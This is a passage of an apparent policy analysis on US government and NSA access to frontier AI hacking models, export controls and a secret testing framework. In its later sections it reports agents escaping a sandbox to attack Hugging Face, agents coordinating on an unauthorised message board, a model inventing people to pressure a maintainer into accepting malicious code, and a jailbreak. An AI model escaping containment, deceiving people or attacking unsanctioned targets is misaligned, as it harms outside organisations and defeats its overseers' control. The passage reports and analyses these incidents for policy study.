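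So different parts of the NSA may have had access to the model on different terms. The red teams used it as Glasswing participants, as a bank or a software company would, and lost access when the programme lost its newest model. Other teams may have had separate agreements covering older versions. It isn't clear which arrangement covered the work with the embedded engineers, or whether the offensive projects stopped. DiMolfetta writes only that the change could disrupt at least some of the agency's work.

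It is unclear when the NSA got Mythos 5 back. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) confirms that the order had affected the NSA and quotes Anthropic's promise to start restoring access the next day. By August, according to the New York Times reporting, the NSA was using some version of Mythos.

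In April, some Pentagon officials were saying that Anthropic's attitude to military work proved it could not be trusted to be there when the military needed it, which Anthropic denied. When the NSA lost a model at short notice in June, the cause was a government order that Anthropic disagreed with. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach to controlling these models "volatile". An agency that rents a model can lose it because the company objects to a use, because the company's wider service goes down, or because another part of the same government intervenes.

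If the NSA held a copy of the weights on its own computers, Anthropic could not switch the model off remotely. But a legal order could still bind the agency, and it would still need Anthropic for new versions, which can be much stronger, as the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was. The embedded engineers add another kind of dependence, because tools built around one model may need substantial work before they run well on another.

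The dependence is less serious if other models can replace Mythos. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without it, according to Vanguardia. A recently retired official told the New York Times that giving it up would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The experts who called Mythos "not uniquely good" would presumably disagree, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview in the British corporate attack. A Pentagon official also told the newspaper that the department had recently added a Google Gemini model to its systems within four days of the model's commercial launch.

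The NSA officials know what they use Mythos for, but they were also arguing to keep it. "Unilateral disarmament" is clearly too strong if a rival American model can do most of the same work. Losing one model for a few weeks was probably a nuisance for the agency and a setback for a few teams. An order covering several companies could cut off access to all the leading American developers at once, which would be far more serious.

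### Allied services

British access depended on even more decisions made elsewhere. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they could use Mythos through the AI Security Institute. The report does not name them, but the NSA's closest equivalent in Britain is GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute got early access to evaluate the model's risks, but an intelligence service has other reasons to want it. How much the British services could do with the model through the institute is unknown. They might have run it on their own problems or only seen the test results.

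Straight Arrow reports that the June order also cut off the institute. If the British services still relied on the institute, they presumably lost Mythos 5 at the same time. The order was aimed at foreigners, so it applied directly to British officials, but it affected the NSA only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. The Commerce Department could have restored the NSA's access without restoring Britain's, and the partial lifting on 26 June covered US institutions.

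Other allies were still asking for access. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said in late May that he was pressing the big AI companies for controlled access to models such as Mythos, according to Threat Beat's *Cyber briefing May 28 2026* (2026). He argued that governments need the tools that attackers are trying to adopt. His agency is responsible for cyberdefence, so his request doesn't show whether Israel's intelligence services had the model. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could sharply change the threat from hackers within months, but the warning doesn't show which members were using Mythos.

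### Access to "all" models

By late August the NSA was openly asking for much more than Mythos. Its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency was also taking a key role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing models. The deputy director, whom Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* identifies as Tim Kosiba, did not say which companies were taking part.

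Access to every model would make the NSA less dependent on any one company. It would also mean that, as in Britain, an intelligence agency would get models partly to test them. Testing a hacking model is hard to separate from using it. A tester who asks a model to attack widely used software may end up with a working zero-day exploit, which an agency that breaks into foreign networks could use in its own operations.

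OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already be an example. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safeguards. Given the NSA's role in the testing programme, its staff may well have handled Astra before the public could. Altman's statement doesn't confirm this or show whether the agency has used Astra for intelligence work.

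## How the US government came to decide who else may have a model

In late April 2026, when the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more companies. The expansion would have brought the number of organisations with access to roughly 120. According to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, officials opposed it because they were worried about security and reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without hindering the government's own use of the model.

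The security worry had some basis, since Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access to Mythos that same week. The worry about computing power had nothing to do with danger. If the report is right, the government wanted other organisations to wait so that its own agencies would get good service. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* connects this to the NSA and suggests that the government wanted to monopolise the model. That goes too far, because about 50 organisations already had Mythos Preview and nobody reported an attempt to take it away from them.

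Anthropic denied that it was short of computing capacity. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was having collaborative talks with the government about bringing in more users. A company has an obvious reason not to admit to a shortage, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering a huge funding round partly to run Mythos at scale. But the claim of a shortage comes from unnamed people, so it is not much better supported than the denial.

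None of these reports names a law that would have let the White House stop the expansion, so the White House seems to have relied on persuasion. Anthropic had good reasons to listen, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court while the White House was working on a way for other agencies to use Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's designation. About five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed. It is not publicly known whether officials had changed their minds, or why.

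### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of that expansion, after his administration had argued about it for weeks. An early draft would have required government reviews of new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A draft that Trump rejected in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

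The stated reason for the order is that advanced AI raises new national security problems that federal agencies need to handle together. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyberdefence agency CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The wording is not entirely clear on whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also rates each model. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* interprets the role as including designating the models.

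The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" makes the government a trusted partner too, and the first one, so an agency could have a model for a month before a bank could start using it to find security flaws in its own systems. The order makes this access subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and use, so a developer could try to negotiate what agencies may do with its model during the 30 days, but the order doesn't specify any limits.

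The developer and the government then choose the later partners together, aiming to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A legal analysis published by Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for this choice. But the order is also meant to widen access in some cases. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

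The order expressly provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This gives developers limited protection, because the provision applies only to that section and a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court. A department with an older power over technology could therefore still use it to block a model, and one did so ten days later.

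### The export-control directive

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, even the NSA.

The letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws. It said that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

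*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the tip had come from a researcher at Amazon and reached the government through Amazon's chief executive. Amazon's cloud business was a launch partner for Mythos Preview, so the company knew Anthropic's models well. The government has not published the evidence, and Anthropic was defending its own product, so outsiders can't tell how serious the jailbreak was.

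Even if the jailbreak was serious, banning foreigners was a strange response, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. The ban also covered Mythos 5, which already answered hacking requests for approved partners, so a way around Fable 5's filters made Mythos 5 no more dangerous. The most likely explanation is that Commerce used the power it had under export law, which restricts access by foreigners.

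The government didn't publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

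On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The organisations on a list he attached no longer needed a licence for themselves or their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff got the same exemption. The government was deciding by name which organisations could use a model, less than four weeks after the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

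Fable 5 came back only after the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. It had filters, yet it stayed off longer than Mythos 5, the stronger product without them, presumably because the government could list the users of Mythos 5 but not those of a public service. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Officially, though, Fable 5 needed no approval. Lutnick's statement didn't explain whether Anthropic had changed its filters or the government had reconsidered.

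Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It said that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new models across the industry. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that requires a fair, transparent process and decisions based on technical grounds. Such a law would give the government considerably more power than the voluntary framework in Trump's order does.

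### Whether export law fits a rented model

Export controls assume that something crosses a border, but the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 normally stay on servers in the United States. Reddie argues that access to a capability crosses the border instead, and that it remains unsettled whether export law covers such access. He also describes a "deemed export", in which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as exporting it even if both sides are in the United States. That would explain how the June letter could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

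There is a case for the government's position. A foreign intelligence service that could send Mythos 5 unlimited requests would get much of the benefit of having the weights, at least until Anthropic noticed and cut off its access. The Commerce Department has also long controlled intangible things such as encryption software and technical data.

But the law works poorly for these models in practice. Reddie notes that models with published weights have so far escaped export restrictions, since nobody can contain a file that anyone can download. The controls therefore apply only to models whose developers can monitor users and cut them off. Even then, the government has little choice over who loses access, because a developer that can't reliably check its users' nationality has to shut off everyone. Commerce withdrew the directive, which left the legal question open.

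### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still off, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

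OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The memo is probably more accurate, because Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved the companies.

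Anthropic had been the cautious party in April, but OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-5.6 widely. It rated the model below Critical on its own scale and thought the strongest version, Sol, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. But it argued that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because such limits keep the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders.

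The request had no stated legal force, but OpenAI had just watched Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market with one letter, and few companies would have felt free to refuse. Lutnick also spoke to Altman two days before the launch because he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI had already been previewing the model with officials before the Anthropic directive, so fear can't fully explain its cooperation.

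### The framework that nobody may photograph

OpenAI said it was accepting the limits while the government worked out a repeatable process. The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but didn't publish it. The executive order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. When asked about this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

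Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models. On 4 August, officials presented the final version to a larger group of companies at the White House but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory, as Axios reported in September. The document was still unpublished that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

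The fullest account of the framework's contents is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, which relies on other press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed (their developers don't publish the weights), state of the art and a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources said it doesn't clearly define the last two terms. A source told Axios that the definition amounts to telling companies they will know a frontier model when they are making one.

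Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days and should do so when it is almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review the model and keep it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing" it. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a company would lose some use of its model while the government tested it. That would be a real safety measure, given how much developers use unreleased models internally.

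The framework has two large gaps. It appears to leave out models with published weights, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most, though no American framework could make a Chinese company submit a model. It also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release. This omission is hard to defend because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

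The secrecy also makes it hard to call the arrangement fully voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to something they hadn't seen. Groups on both sides of the debate over regulation object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public.

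In practice the process may be milder than Thierer fears, since by Altman's account officials asked for no changes to GPT-6 Astra's safeguards.

### The NSA as tester, adviser and user

The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA also helped design the framework that gives the government early access to such models and a say in who gets them next. The agency uses the models too, reportedly for work against foreign networks.

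These roles can conflict. A low threshold gives the government more models a month early. If the list of partners is short, fewer companies look for flaws, so a flaw the NSA has found and kept secret stays useful for longer. An agency that relies on a model may also be reluctant to conclude that the model is unsafe for anyone to run.

Some of the NSA's interests weigh against secrecy. It has to protect military networks that run commercial software, so it benefits when the makers of that software fix their products. There is no public evidence that the agency has skewed a rating or kept a company off a list for its own advantage. The nearest thing to it is the reported worry about computing power in April, which the report didn't attribute to the NSA. But the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished, so outsiders would have little chance of finding such evidence if it existed.

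Defenders of the arrangement can reply that nobody else has the skill. To judge whether a model could break into a well-defended foreign ministry or power grid, a tester needs to know how such networks are defended and what hostile hackers can already do. The NSA knows this from its own operations, and much of it is secret. A classified test's questions are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, a problem OpenAI had with Astra's perfect score on a test of exploit writing.

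This is a good reason for the NSA to help with the testing and for keeping the test questions secret, but a much weaker reason for its director to make the final decision. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is not an intelligence agency, built tests that clearly separated Mythos Preview from earlier models. The US Commerce Department also has its own testing centre. The order gives Commerce a consulting role in the wider process, through NIST, but doesn't name it among those the NSA director must consult about the determination.

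The NSA could run the tests and pass the results to a civilian body, which would decide. Expertise in breaking into networks doesn't help much in deciding whether a hospital or a foreign bank should have a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian-led framework for much the same reason. She told Nolan that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

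### Whether the government has favourites

A government that helps choose a developer's customers can use that power to punish the developer. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the order could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was an obvious potential target, given its feud with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress in April that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. Just Security reports that the June directive made some people suspect the government was targeting Anthropic.

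The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion that the directive was a punishment, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration and still had to limit its model. OpenAI's early cooperation doesn't fully explain why it got a request while Anthropic got an order, since Anthropic says it also worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The timing explains more of the difference, because Fable 5 was already on sale when the Amazon tip arrived and officials could no longer ask Anthropic to delay it. On this evidence, the directive looks more like a rushed decision than a punishment, though the government could have shown this by publishing its reasons.

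There is clearer evidence that large companies have an advantage over small ones. Three large companies commented on the draft framework, and only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller developers told Nolan that they worried customers would prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Even developers that aren't reviewed because they publish their weights could lose business. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand criticized the administration's approach more broadly, calling it "ad hoc" and saying that companies needed clear rules instead of constantly changing dictates.

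### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Elon Musk and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, as ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* reports. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and a separate order issued the same day requires federal agencies to use the term. The companies promised internal controls that track what their models can do, teams to run these controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

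Trump called the accord morally binding, but its commitments are voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests they could have some legal effect over time by shaping what people expect of a reasonable AI company, including one that didn't sign. None of the four commitments deals with who may have a model, so the accord doesn't change the NSA's role under the June order.

In early October Trump created a new federal body for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but he is a former corporate lawyer and financial regulator rather than a career intelligence officer. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the other leaders include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and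 the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Still, the administration has moved further from the civilian oversight that Trahan wants, because the official who coordinates AI policy across the government now also oversees the agencies that use the most restricted models.

The force is a task force, with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be. If the clock started with Trump's announcement, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", which suggests that he will not recommend strict limits. But the force's charter also tells it to review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, one of the gaps in the August framework. (The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, despite its similar name,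 is only its existing AI office, which the department renamed in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.)

Company representatives met US officials again in early December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). They also want the independent committee that will judge their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027.

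## Whether fewer, vetted users make a dangerous model acceptable

In April, White House officials opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview because they worried about computing power and feared that someone would misuse the model, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion*. At the same time, officials were looking for more ways to use Anthropic's models inside the government. The two positions are consistent if a dangerous model does less harm with a few known users than with many strangers. This is probably the best argument for letting an intelligence agency have a model that the public can't have. The argument is fairly strong for the risk of misuse but much weaker for the risks of theft and unsanctioned actions.

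### The argument as a sum

Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For a dangerous model, it has three parts:

*Yearly expected harm = (users × chance of serious misuse per user × loss) + (chance of theft × loss) + (autonomous runs × chance of a harmful unsanctioned action per run × loss)*

An autonomous run is a job that a model works through on its own over many steps. The loss differs in each case, since a thief with a copy of the weights can do far more damage than one customer with a login.

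Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million members of the public use a model and 1 in 100,000 of them seriously misuses it each year. That makes 10 serious misuses a year. If instead only a thousand people at an agency use it, and 1 in 10,000 of them seriously misuses it each year, there is an average of one serious misuse every ten years. The agency's rate per person is ten times higher, which is plausible if its staff have a model without filters and their job is breaking into computers. But the agency has a thousandth as many users, so restricting the model to it is still safer than releasing it to the public, unless the agency's average misuse does more than 100 times as much damage.

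A factor of 100 is a large margin, but an agency could exceed it. A lone criminal might lock up a company's files, while an agency could disable a country's telephone network or spy on its own country's population. Agency staff also follow orders, so one bad decision at the top can set hundreds of people to work on the same harmful project. Vetting does little to prevent this, because it checks whether employees are trustworthy, not whether their orders are good.

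The result also depends on what counts as misuse. The figure of 0.1 includes only acts the agency would consider wrong. A ministry in Beijing would consider an NSA break-in harmful even if American rules allowed it. If half of the thousand staff each break into one foreign system a year, and each break-in counts as a serious harm, the agency's total is 500, which is 50 times the public's. Defenders of espionage can reply that such break-ins are the reason for giving the agency the model. That may be right, but then the benefits of espionage have to justify the exception, because the small number of users no longer does.

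Filters that stopped 99% of misuse by the public would cut the public's total from 10 to 0.1, the same as the agency's. Nobody knows whether the filters on a model like Fable 5 are that effective against determined attackers.

The estimate should also include theft and unsanctioned actions by the model, with harm measured in units of one average misuse by the public. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone steals the weights, and that a theft does as much harm as 1,000 misuses. This adds 1 to the expected harm each year. Suppose also that the agency carries out 10,000 autonomous runs a year, and that 1 in 10,000 leads to an unsanctioned action as harmful as one misuse. This adds another 1. The agency's expected harm is now 2.1, of which misuse by staff accounts for only about a twentieth, so eliminating that misuse entirely would reduce the total only to 2.

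A public release carries these risks too, probably with many more autonomous runs, so the agency could still be a safer user than the public. But in April, the alternative to giving the NSA access was to leave the model with about 50 companies and other organisations, not to release it publicly. Compared with that alternative, the agency's 2.1 is additional harm, which the benefits of its access have to offset.

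### The unauthorised access to Mythos

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that it would restrict the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) bases this account on an unnamed person and on documents. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the evidence is considerably better than for most claims about who has used Mythos.

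The group's method was not very sophisticated. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past habits, which it knew about from an earlier leak from Mercor, an AI training startup. Its members had reportedly been using Mythos ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the problem had spread further. It doesn't seem to have published its findings.

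David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "was bound to happen". Thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and each new organisation made a leak more likely. For example, if each of 40 organisations has a 2% chance of leaking a login in a given year (another invented number), the chance of at least one leak is about 55%, rising to about 98% with 200 organisations.

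Lindner's objection applies more strongly to expanding Project Glasswing than to giving the NSA access. Adding one organisation to the existing 40 raises the chance of a leak by less than a percentage point, and the NSA is probably better at guarding logins than most companies. On this point, the White House had a reasonable case against adding 70 more organisations.

Lindner's further conclusion, that China already had access if a random Discord group could get in, doesn't follow. The group had help from someone with a contractor's access, and nobody has published evidence that a foreign government got the same help. A foreign spy using a stolen login would also have to send requests to servers that Anthropic monitors and can shut off. That protection is limited, since the Discord group reportedly used the model for two weeks before Bloomberg's report.

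Theft of the weights would be much worse, though there is no public evidence that it has happened. In October, a security startup called Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems. Its human researchers tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then found a way in through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral read salary data and internal messages but did not reach the weights or the source code, and Anthropic says it cut off the intruders the same day. LM Neuquén's *Entraron hasta la cocina* reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated what the break-in meant for national security.

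The break-in raises the estimated chance of theft somewhat, but mostly for the copy that Anthropic holds whether or not the NSA uses the model. If the NSA sends its requests to Anthropic's servers, its use adds little to this risk, but a classified installation may require a second copy of the weights. The agency may guard that copy better than Anthropic guards the first, but foreign intelligence services also try harder to break into the NSA than almost anywhere else.

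### Well-meaning users and unsanctioned actions

The clearest evidence of unsanctioned actions by AI models comes from organisations that were trying to make AI safer. In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that models had attacked real targets during hacking tests, and Anthropic found earlier cases of its own. All three had switched off the usual filters to measure what the models could do.

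OpenAI was testing AI agents (models working autonomously with tools) in a sandbox that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service. They then broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that might help them solve their test problems. The model behind most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It harmed an outside company even though it had no customers to vet.

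The agents also helped each other. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board during the week of the attack, and about 700 joined in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses a fixed chance of harm per run. When one agent can pass a stolen password to hundreds of others, the chance per run rises with the number of agents, so doubling the runs can more than double the harm.

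Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which involved models breaking into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. In the worst case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. One of them, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

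AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the runs, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

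| Tester | Internet access during the tests | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents found a way through | About 700 of about 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs broke into real systems |
| AISI | Open on purpose | 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real targets |

Anthropic's count gives a rate of about 1 run in 23,500, and AISI's gives about 1 in 12. If an agency made 10,000 autonomous runs a year, Anthropic's rate would mean fewer than one unsanctioned action every two years, and AISI's would mean about 820 a year. Neither number is a good forecast for the NSA. AISI's runs all used one difficult kind of exercise, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's runs covered many different tests, most of which probably gave the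 model less reason to look for an unusual workaround. Both figures are also rates of unsanctioned action, while the formula uses the rate of actual harm, which is lower.

An offensive cyber operation against a foreign network would have much in common with AISI's exercise. The target would be difficult, the model would be connected to the outside world, and the agency would presumably want the filters off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. An agency that gets a less restricted version because it is trusted therefore gives up one of the main protections against unsanctioned actions, which can increase this part of the expected harm.

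When AISI tested the models, it did not tell them to leave real people alone, and it had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The NSA could give narrower instructions and have an experienced operator approve each step. That would help, but OpenAI's experience shows that people can still miss warnings. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

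People still dispute how much the models are to blame. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of model training. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This later explanation also covers AISI's incident. It is more worrying for an agency because better network settings wouldn't remove either problem.

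The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' products, though some commentators wondered if they were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI doesn't sell a model, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

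A better reply to the alarm is that these were tests designed to push models to their limits, and ordinary use is calmer. AISI said in August that it had seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations, all built by the same outside firm, in which its models had reached the open internet. But in October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, including some from the company's own everyday use of Claude. Some of the milder cases involved websites belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, so the reply still holds for serious attacks, but not for unsanctioned actions in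 general.

### What the defenders' head start is worth

The best-documented benefit of restricted access is that it gives defenders time to repair their software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind large websites, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

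Restricting access helps only for a limited time, because models with published weights are catching up. Semafor reported in June that the best of them were less than a year behind the frontier, which roughly fits Anthropic's own forecast of six to 12 months. Semafor's figure is a rough one for general ability, and the gap in hacking could be wider or narrower. Once anyone can download a comparable model, keeping Mythos Preview off the market no longer protects anyone, and users can remove any filters from the model they download.

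Withholding a model mostly delays misuse. In the earlier example, a public release led to 10 serious misuses a year. If an equally capable open model arrives after nine months, withholding the first one prevents about 7.5 misuses. Repairs outlast that delay, since a flaw that Mozilla fixes stays fixed. The lasting value of a head start therefore depends mostly on how much software the defenders repair. Anthropic had already found in June that checking and installing fixes was slower than finding flaws.

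The need for a head start is a reason to give Mythos to the people who maintain software, so it supports the NSA's access only when the agency is helping with repairs. The agency's tests of classified government systems fit this argument well. Breaking into foreign networks doesn't, and a flaw that the agency keeps secret for that purpose remains unfixed when attackers get their own models.

Restricting access also delays defenders who aren't on the list of trusted users. When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in, the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish its staff from attackers. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to reconstruct about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme afterwards. A list of trusted users has to exist before an emergency,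 and nobody can predict everyone who will need to be on it. Lindner thinks defenders who don't use AI can't keep up with attackers.

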